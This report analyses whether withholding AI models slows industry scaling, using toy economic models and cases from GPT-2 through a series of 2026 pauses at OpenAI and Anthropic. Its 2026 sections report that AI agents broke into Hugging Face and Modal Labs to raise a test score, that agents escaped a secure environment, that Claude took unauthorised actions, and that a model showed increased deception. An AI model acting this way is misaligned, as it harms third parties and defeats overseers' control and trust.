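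Competitors that catch up quickly could limit how long restraint lasts. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, withholding the original model no longer keeps that ability from anyone who can run the open one. In the toy model, a developer that relied mostly on customers and delayed a release by three months chose 64% of its normal compute. A four-month delay would cut this to 54%, and a seven-month delay to 28%. At 28%, the developer would be about 11 months behind schedule if compute grows fourfold a year. These figures would understate the effect of the delay if customers had moved to the open-weight model by the time of release.

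Trailing laboratories also affect how much a leader gains from scaling. If customers can get slightly older capabilities almost free, they will pay only for the difference between those and the best model. This makes a modest lead less profitable but gives the leader a strong reason to stay well ahead. Withholding a model protects the lead by preventing rivals from training on its outputs, so it could make a large training run more attractive to a developer that expects to sell the model eventually.

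### Withholding delays only those with no other route

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models who has to wait when a laboratory withholds a dangerous AI system it has already trained, and whether withholding it benefits society. The analysis doesn't include the decision to train the next system, but its account of delay also applies to rival laboratories.

Commey first assumes that the time until a group gets an adequate substitute (another AI model that can do the same job) follows an exponential distribution. This means a group without a substitute is equally likely to get one in the next month however long it has already waited. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

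A group may have several routes to a substitute for a withheld model, such as its own research, theft, distillation or a foreign release. It uses whichever succeeds first, and if the routes are independent, their rates add. In Commey's main example, skilled attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders, such as software maintainers, have a rate of 0.70 per year and wait about 1.43 years.

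Releasing a model helps a group at a given date only if that group would otherwise still lack a substitute. After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more, and withholding it leaves attackers with an advantage.

Commey then adds the harm from unskilled misuse, the benefits of wide access and the drawback of being unable to recall published weights. The model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the best policy was open weights with safeguards in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and lightly restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for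 the assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

The rule that rates add up also applies to scaling. For example, two rival laboratories might each be able to distill a new model at a rate of 1 per year if its developer puts it on sale. The stronger laboratory could also develop an equivalent by itself at a rate of 2 per year, and the weaker one at 0.25.

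| Rival | Average wait if it can distil the model | Average wait if it can't | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Weak | 9.6 months | 48 months | 38.4 months |

Withholding the model therefore delays the strong rival very little, although that rival is the most likely to train a larger model next. The numbers are invented, and an exponential distribution exaggerates how often a laboratory could catch up within days. But the pattern matches Cottier's estimates, in which private code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months.

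Commey's formula for defenders also suggests how long a limited release needs to last. Defenders benefit from early access if they can put protection in place before attackers get a substitute. At the example's rates, the chance of this is about 60% with six months of early access, 70% with a year and 72% with no time limit. A company that withheld a model only for this reason would gain little safety from a second year but could lose a lot of revenue.

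### When one developer holds back

The effect of one developer's restraint depends only partly on whether rivals can catch up. Restraint might also change how much rivals want to spend, and it isn't obvious whether they would want to spend more or less.

The earlier race, in which each developer's chance of winning is its share of the combined compute, can show how this works. If winning is worth V₁ to the first developer and V₂ to the second, and each chooses its best response to the other, the first spends

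V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and the second spends the same with V₁ and V₂ exchanged. Normally both prizes are worth 1 and each developer spends 0.25. Now let the first developer, which gets 80% of its value from customers, lose half of that customer value because it holds models back. Its prize falls to 0.6. What happens to the second developer's prize depends on where the customers go.

| Value of winning to the rival | Restrained developer's compute | Rival's compute | Combined compute |
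|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 1.0 | 56% of normal | 94% | 75% |
| Rises to 1.2 | 53% | 107% | 80% |
| Falls to 0.8 | 59% | 78% | 69% |

In the first row, the rival cuts back slightly because it faces a weaker opponent. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rival's largest training run ends up only two or three weeks behind schedule. The restrained developer will probably lose its place at the frontier without slowing the frontier much.

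In the second row, winning is worth more to the rival because it can pick up the customers the other developer has stopped serving, so it trains a larger model than it otherwise would. This is the usual argument that careful companies shouldn't hold back alone. A small increase in the prize, from 1.0 to about 1.09, is enough to bring the rival back to its normal spending.

But customers can also reduce the pressure on a rival. If the rival knows that the winner won't release its model, it can keep selling its own even if it comes second, so losing the race is less serious. In the third row, this leads the rival to cut its compute by 22%. The effect depends on the rival believing that the winner will hold its model back. If the rival expects a release as soon as testing ends, it still has to prepare to compete with that model.

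When a norm imposed the same loss on both developers in the earlier example, each spent 60% of its normal amount and the largest run fell about four months behind. The same restraint therefore slows the frontier much more when both developers share it, even though a developer acting alone gives up slightly more of its own compute.

Rivals may not respond for a while when a developer holds back a model. A developer that ordered its chips 12 to 18 months ago will probably use them whatever a competitor decides today, and one that mainly wants AI for its own advertising business or for national security doesn't care much about a competitor's customers. If one rival does slow down, another developer can fill the gap.

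When a company withholds a model, its rivals have to guess how far ahead it is, and a laboratory that fears it is far behind may spend more to protect itself. Publishing test results would reduce this fear but would also bring back some of the publicity that encourages imitation.

### Leaders lose less from staying closed

Some developers have competitive reasons, apart from safety, to withhold their models. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. A team that opens its model gains some progress from outside contributors but also helps its rivals. It should therefore open the model only if its own gain is at least as large as the resulting gain in its best rival's position.

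Suppose three teams have scores of 10, 8 and 4, and each would gain 1 point from outside contributors by opening its model. If the leader opens its model and the second team learns enough from it to gain 2 points, the leader's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1. If the last team opens its model, the leader already knows nearly everything in it and gains perhaps 0.2 points, so the last team ends up 5.2 points behind instead of 6. The leader is therefore better off staying closed and the last team is better off opening its model, which is how Mladenovic and colleagues interpret their result.

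The same comparison applies if a team can open its model partly, for example by publishing the weights but not the training data. How much the team releases depends on whether releasing a little more would help it more than it would help its best rival.

A safety norm against publishing weights would change little for the leading developers, which would mostly withhold them anyway. Developers further behind would lose outside contributions and one of their few ways to attract attention, so the norm could widen the leader's advantage.

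In this theoretical model, though, total progress always falls when a team closes an AI model that would have helped everyone. A team's progress is the sum of its own work, its gain from outside contributors and what it learns from others, and secrecy removes the last two without replacing them. A norm of secrecy could slow the whole field while leaving the leader better off than its rivals.

The model leaves out revenue, training costs and decisions about how much to scale, and it assumes that every team knows exactly what openness would bring. It also fits open weights better than hosted models. A developer that sells access through an API keeps its weights and still earns money, and Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income, user data and control over the products that others build. Companies that release models this way give up very little that they need for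 the next training run, though they may call it restraint.

### Sharing in-house models with rivals

This suggests that a norm against public release leaves a gap. A developer that uses a withheld model in-house has a research tool its rivals lack, and the better the tool, the more the developer gains from building it first. A 2026 proposal would close the gap by legally requiring any laboratory that uses a new model in-house to offer it to researchers at rival laboratories as well.

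The sharing rule is meant to make companies less eager to automate AI research. Suppose company A has the best coding agents and company B has the best scientific data. Today A can use its agents to catch up with B in science. Under the rule, B could use A's agents too, while keeping its data to itself, so A would be paying for B's research tools. Each company would therefore prefer to let another build the best research model, and if they all wait for someone else to do it, progress slows without any limit on training.

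Companies see their models as a competitive advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API because OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's coding tools.

How well free-riding would work depends on how much of a research model's value comes from the advantage it gives its owner. If a model costs 10 to build, gives an advantage worth 15 and brings in 5 from sales, the company would build it today but not under the rule, which would leave only the 5 from sales. If sales bring in 12, the company would build it either way. Coding agents sell very well, so the second case may be more realistic for now.

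A rule that gave every company access to the best model could speed up research at first. If one of four companies has a model that makes its research 1.7 times as fast, and the other three have models that make theirs 1.3 times as fast, the average is 1.4. Giving all four the best model raises the average to 1.7, so research across the field goes about 21% faster until the companies start investing less. More companies would also be close to the frontier, which would make it harder for them to agree on a slowdown.

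A regulator would have to stop companies from offering rivals a weakened version of the model or charging a price nobody would pay. Laboratories in other countries could carry on as before unless their governments joined in. If the developer withheld the model because it was dangerous, sharing it with several competitors would mean it could leak from more places.

A rule requiring companies to share their best models would slow scaling most if companies also limited public releases. Public sales would then no longer pay for a model, and using it in-house would no longer give its owner a lead. But a company can't create this combination alone, because it would fall behind if it shared its best model and its rivals didn't share theirs.

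## Did holding models back slow scaling between 2019 and 2023?

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic each trained a large language model and kept it from the public for months or years. In November 2022, by contrast, OpenAI let anyone use ChatGPT for free. A company considering holding a model back on its own can compare what developers trained after withholding a model with what they trained after releasing one, though nobody designed these cases as experiments.

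### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI released only the smallest version and withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The decision caused an uproar because, as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) explains, researchers in the field normally expected each other to share such material.

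OpenAI admitted that other groups could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended this decision and argued that developers had to consider how released models could be misused if AI research was to keep progressing.

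Many academics disagreed. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), they complained that GPT-2 was just a larger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was undecided and tried to work out what secrecy would achieve. The previous GPT had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so training it on eighty rented chips for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error.

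By this estimate, OpenAI had given people at least a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software company before they publish a flaw. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people trying to detect it could not. Howard concluded that both options were bad, because releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would weaken the defences.

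Very little of this debate was about scaling. Howard came closest by remarking that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that something is possible. OpenAI had already done that by publishing a paper and samples of GPT-2's writing, even though it withheld the full model. It also made a public case for building a larger model by predicting that more compute and data would improve performance further, and it ended the announcement by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

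By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some followed OpenAI in holding back their larger models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar model called Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own. But on August 22, two computer science graduates from Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. By then the delay had lasted six months. OpenAI released the full-sized original on November 5. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 people in the field between 2019 and 2021, judges that attempts like this to change how researchers share their work had some minor successes but made slow progress overall.

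Meanwhile, the largest models kept growing.

| Date | Largest GPT-2 anyone could download | Larger model announced that month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | – |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Megatron-LM (NVIDIA), 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | 774 million | T5 (Google), 11 billion |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | – |
| February 2020 | 1.5 billion | Turing-NLG (Microsoft), 17 billion |
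| May 2020 | 1.5 billion | GPT-3 (OpenAI), 175 billion |

Google published the weights of T5 while OpenAI was still withholding a model about a seventh of its size. T5 was less suited to producing fake news, because Google had built it more for tasks such as translation and answering questions than for free writing. But OpenAI's restraint clearly hadn't persuaded others to stop at 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI itself trained a model more than a hundred times as large within 15 months.

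The delayed release of GPT-2 is a weak test of whether restraint slows scaling, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing that it needed for the next training run. It planned to give GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales. The delay also didn't deter Microsoft from investing $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, while the full model was still unreleased. It probably held up a few small groups that wanted to study or adapt a large model, but those groups weren't going to train a model the size of GPT-3.

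### Google and DeepMind

Google held back much larger models for much longer. Its chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters when Google described it in January 2020. Meena's successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion, and in April 2022 Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion. Google first let small groups try LaMDA in August 2022, and opened PaLM to selected developers in March 2023. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, finished the 280-billion-parameter Gopher at the end of 2020 and never offered it to the public.

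Safety was at least part of the reason Google held back Meena and LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two researchers who worked on both, pressed for a release. Meena's developers would have accepted a limited release like GPT-2's, but Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then at Google, has recalled being frustrated that LaMDA couldn't launch, and ITPro reports that many colleagues had raised safety concerns about the model.

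Google also had commercial reasons to be careful. Former and current employees told Fox Business that executives feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Entrepreneur reported that in December 2022 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". A Google spokesman instead cited the large gap between a research prototype and a reliable product.

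Safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate here because a chatbot that insults people is both a safety problem and a commercial one. The safety worries were mostly about false, biased or offensive answers, which are much less serious than the dangers that led companies to withhold models in 2026. Commercial motives probably explain why Google waited so long to release a chatbot, since OpenAI knew about the same flaws but had no search business to protect, and it released ChatGPT anyway.

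Whatever its reasons for holding models back, Google could keep scaling because advertising paid for its research and it had uses for the models in its own products. For example, the Google Assistant team tested LaMDA for answering users' questions.

Safety research also gave Google and DeepMind reasons to train larger models. Google's paper *LaMDA* (2022) compared versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Scale alone improved the quality of the answers but did little for their safety. Fine-tuning on people's judgments improved both, and larger models benefited more from safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. A team that wanted to make LaMDA safe enough to release therefore had good reason to fine-tune it rather than make it smaller.

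Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that developers could often deal with harms better after pretraining. Because pretraining a large model is expensive, developers do it rarely and are slow to correct mistakes made at that stage, but they can quickly change fine-tuning, monitoring or access. The paper lists controlled and staged release among the possible measures, and says that a central motivation for the work was to use language models in developing safe AI. On this view, restraint in release helps make it acceptable to train a large model.

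Google lost some important staff because it withheld LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but wouldn't promise a public release. They left in late 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In 2024, Google brought both back through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Their departure didn't stop PaLM, but it shows that missing out on recognition and users can matter to the people a laboratory most needs.

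The best evidence that Google scaled more slowly than it could have comes from its co-founder Sergey Brin. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, the company "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He said it was also too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

One mistake could plausibly have led to the other, though Brin didn't claim that it did, and both could have come from not taking the technology seriously enough, which he also admitted. If Google had released Meena in 2020 and tens of millions of people had used it, its executives would have found it much easier to justify ordering more chips. Google would also have learned sooner how much people wanted a chatbot, which it could hardly have learned from in-house testing.

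Google's caution might have slowed OpenAI too. For two years after GPT-3, customers couldn't use most of the models that could have competed with it, so OpenAI had little reason to rush a successor. It published GPT-3 15 months after announcing GPT-2, but took another 27 months to finish training GPT-4. Some observers at the time thought it was busy turning GPT-3 into a product and saw no serious competition.

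However, the gap was long partly because GPT-4 was such a large step up from GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of about 6.5 a year, much faster than the fourfold rate used as an illustration earlier. OpenAI may have released fewer models because its rivals were holding back, but there is little sign that it scaled slowly.

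### Claude in 2022

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. The company said it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It began selling Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. After a few months of testing with partners such as Notion and Quora, it launched the model in March 2023, nearly a year after training it.

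Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic gave up a product it could probably have sold. It was trying to avoid a race as well as misuse, so this is the closest any developer came in this period to withholding a model to slow scaling elsewhere. Withholding the model spared its rivals one more source of competitive pressure for several months. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the release of ChatGPT that November started the race anyway.

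Holding Claude back doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's own work much. The company raised $580 million in April 2022 without a product on sale, and it launched Claude 2 in July 2023, four months after the first version. It raised far more after releasing Claude, with Amazon promising up to $4 billion in September 2023 and Google up to $2 billion the following month. By then, investors were eager to back almost any serious AI company, so it's impossible to tell how much of that money Anthropic would have raised without releasing Claude.

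Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for these models, so it's hard to judge whether the wait delayed its next training run. It's also hard to judge how much the wait benefited the rest of the field, since news of a secret model can leak and encourage rivals anyway. Anthropic's choice would have mattered more if nobody else had been about to release a good chatbot.

### Forecasts for GPT-4

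OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and waited about seven months to launch it, until March 14, 2023. During that time, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason for spending this time on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model.

Published versions of the card differ on how long OpenAI spent on safety work. The version on OpenAI's website and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) both give six months, while another version of the card that readers quoted at launch gives eight. OpenAI says it started some of this work before training ended, so even eight months is possible.

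OpenAI would have needed some of the months before GPT-4's release even without safety concerns. It spent part of that time training the model to follow instructions and make fewer things up, and it had to do much of this before selling the model. The launched version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on one test of avoiding invented facts. OpenAI never said how soon it would have released GPT-4 if safety had not been a concern.

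OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, publicity or method of commercialisation, would affect signs of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI launched the model without waiting the extra six months.

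These forecasts are among the most direct evidence on whether delaying a release slows the field, and they suggest that it does. But OpenAI called the approach experimental and published no effect sizes. The forecast would have been right whether holding the model back for another six months delayed rivals' next training runs by a week or by half a year. Acceleration risk also includes lower safety standards, so a delay could reduce that risk without slowing scaling.

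OpenAI also looked at how GPT-4 might affect other countries, and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand there for competing products. That demand would give foreign developers a reason to train larger models, and it depends on people being able to see what GPT-4 can do. OpenAI was more doubtful about quiet publicity, because it had learned from recent launches that this has limited effect when a new ability is easy for people to use.

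### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a low-key "research preview". It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that customers could already use through OpenAI's API. The main new feature was a free website where anyone could talk to the model. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months.

Rivals responded almost immediately. Google created a "Green Lane" to speed up safety and fairness reviews and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. On January 27, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a Google spokesperson saying the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. Ten days later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft had meanwhile agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times its 2019 investment.

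Spending on chips rose too. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, had data-centre revenue of $3.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022 and $14.5 billion in the same quarter of 2023. Alphabet's total capital spending rose only slightly, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. A lag of about a year would make sense if companies order chips well in advance.

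ChatGPT wasn't the only cause of the investment boom. GPT-4, a much better model, came out in March 2023, and Nvidia had just started selling a faster generation of chips. But the timing of the boom and the reactions of Google and Microsoft make it unlikely that ChatGPT had only a small effect. Its release is the strongest evidence from the period that releasing models speeds up spending on AI. Without ChatGPT, the boom would probably still have come, since Anthropic had Claude, Google had LaMDA and Character had put a chatbot online in September 2022. It seems plausible that the boom would have come a year later, but not five years later.

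It's less clear that a norm of safety-based restraint would have prevented ChatGPT's release. OpenAI was already selling access to similar models and didn't consider this one especially dangerous. It was also holding back its strongest model, GPT-4, at the time, so a rule against releasing the most capable models would still have allowed the release of ChatGPT, which did more than any other launch to speed up the race.

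More money also didn't lead directly to better pretraining. ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI far more to spend, but much of that had to go on serving the new users, and the company's pretraining improved little for almost three years after GPT-4.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Google is the best comparison because it withheld its large language models before ChatGPT and released them afterwards. The figures below combine published numbers with outside estimates.

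| Google model | Announced | Training compute | Access for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Downloadable weights |
| Meena | January 2020 | About 10²³ FLOP | None |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None at first; selected developers from March 2023 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Hosted access from February 2024 |

The compute used to train Google's largest language models grew by a factor of about 5.7 a year from T5 to PaLM. It grew by a factor of about 6 a year from PaLM to Gemini Ultra, after the release of ChatGPT had led Google to abandon its caution. On these figures, withholding models made almost no difference to how fast Google scaled them.

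This comparison is uncertain, though. Counting from Meena instead of T5 gives growth of only about fourfold a year before ChatGPT. The figure for Gemini Ultra is an Epoch AI estimate, and if it is off by a factor of two in either direction, growth after ChatGPT was anywhere from fourfold to ninefold a year. Restraint may have had no effect on Google, or it may have cut growth from sixfold to fourfold. If it did cut growth by that much, PaLM had only about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, which put it about six months behind.

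OpenAI's growth of 6.5 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 fits the second possibility slightly better, since OpenAI was selling access to its models while Google wasn't. But those sales can't have paid for the difference, because OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly about $28 million, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Most of the money came from Microsoft. OpenAI also believed in scale more firmly than Google did, which would have made it scale faster regardless of what either company released.

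Companies can clearly keep scaling models without releasing them to the public. Google and DeepMind did so for years, and OpenAI finished GPT-4 before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Any estimate of how much faster scaling would have gone with earlier releases is mostly guesswork, but holding models back seems at least as likely to have delayed Google by several months as to have caused no delay.

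The period is weak evidence of how withholding models would affect a company that now depends on selling them. None of these developers needed revenue from customers to fund its next training run, so withholding a model took away little of their money for scaling. Anthropic easily went a year without a release in 2022, but in 2026 it pays for most of its compute from sales, so doing the same would now be far more expensive.

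## What happened to training when models were held back in 2026?

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both depended on sales, and both held models back. The US government also restricted two of their models. The last column of the table lists any change in training that followed, whatever the cause. A dash marks a stage with no reported release.

| Model | In-house use began | Limited release | Public release | Change to later training |
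|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | February 24 | April, to selected organisations | None by the end of June | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | By June | – | June 9, but under US export controls by the end of the month | None |
| GPT-5.6 | By June | Late June, with the government approving customers one by one | None by the end of June | None reported |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By August | – | Not planned as of August | No broad slowdown |
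| GPT-6 Astra | By early August | – | Early September | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run put on hold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | – | Planned for October, then shelved | OpenAI had already paused training over a separate incident |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | – | November | None reported |
| New Claude models, autumn | By November, with limits on at least one | – | On hold until misuse safeguards improve | Next pretraining run moved from November to January |

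### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos on February 24, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from about the end of June. Selected organisations got access in April. The public got its first model of the same class, Fable 5, on June 9, which was 15 weeks after staff started using Mythos.

Anthropic kept training models while it withheld Mythos, and by August it had Model 2, which was apparently stronger. Withholding Mythos put little pressure on its budget because its other models were selling very well.

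The blog post argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its author sees little risk of global catastrophe from a model at that level, and worries that such delays widen the gap between what labs have internally and what the public can use, while development continues.

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. By the end of the month the government had also put export controls on Fable. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that these controls may have delayed Anthropic's in-house use of Fable too, but did not delay development.

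Government restrictions are a useful comparison because the company doesn't choose their timing. A company that withholds its own model can do so when it has little to lose, for instance when a better one is nearly ready, whereas a government can step in just as sales are about to start.

Even so, OpenAI's next model wasn't noticeably late. Six weeks after the report about GPT-5.6, OpenAI was already testing Astra, which went on sale in early September. But OpenAI had probably started training Astra well before June, so this timing doesn't show how it responds to lost sales. The restrictions could have discouraged a later training run, but only if OpenAI expected the government to treat its next models the same way.

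### The Hugging Face breach and Astra

OpenAI paused model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked two other companies during testing. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, to try to get a higher score. METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and says it forced the pause.

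OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

A second problem followed within weeks. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is at this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all in-house work on Astra that didn't yet meet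 stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights.

By August 18, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns.

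OpenAI's explanations for the pause differ a little. Altman linked it to the breach, while the company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its written statement, it cited the breach, the Astra results and rapid progress in its research. The differences matter little here because none of these reasons involves lost sales.

Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the breach, so it couldn't have been a consequence of release. Keeping those models in-house hadn't protected Hugging Face. In Astra's case, the same test results led OpenAI to restrict both training and release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Each piece of work on Astra could resume once it met the new security rules, without waiting until OpenAI could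 sell the model, which suggests that the delayed release didn't cause the slowdown in training.

Astra was on sale about a month after the August 7 announcement. By September 11, according to Siddiqui, Altman had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a voluntary safety pause alongside rival laboratories, although agreement with them looked difficult.

The two-week pause was short compared with how fast training compute grows. If compute in the largest run grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay means that the largest run on a given date has about 5% less compute than it otherwise would. OpenAI also describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards, and a significant amount of Astra work was still paused on August 18.

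The new safeguards could set OpenAI back further than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If half of a company's research compute went to monitored inference, the same research would need 10% more chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about three and a half weeks to grow by 10%.

### The second pause at OpenAI

The new security measures soon failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI had paused training again after agents escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend. Two days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

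On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training in offline environments, which it had tested by having its strongest models try to break out. The second pause therefore seems to have lasted about a month, twice as long as the first. A containment failure had again caused the pause, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop even if it had never planned to sell the models.

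Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic said it would soon explain how it planned to help coordinate a slower pace across companies.

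### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

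This is the clearest case of release restraint in 2026, because OpenAI gave up a finished product shortly before it was due to go on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for an upgrade.

OpenAI's staff partly credited Codex for the pretraining insights behind GPT-6.2, which suggests that they pretrained a new base model rather than repairing GPT-6.1. A frontier model takes months to pretrain and fine-tune, so work on GPT-6.2 had probably begun before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

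Overlapping projects make it much cheaper to withhold a single model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and has three in progress at any time. If it shelves one, customers wait two more months for a new model, and the other projects continue on schedule. The company loses the revenue the shelved model would have added in those two months, but it keeps selling the previous model. It would lose far more if every new model failed the same test.

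Training at OpenAI was already on hold because of the escape when the news about GPT-6.1 broke. Nothing suggests that the decision to shelve the model prolonged the pause, though both the escape and the decision probably added to the pressure for stricter rules.

Several scientists who commented on the decision wanted OpenAI to withhold the model but continue its research. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and would slow deployment while researchers continue the work needed to understand the risks. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomes the decision but wants independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University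 of Sheffield, is more sceptical and thinks that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes.

### Three delays at Anthropic

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages on release and in-house use. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, automated filters that detect dangerous requests, and this pushed back some launches. It had also limited in-house use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

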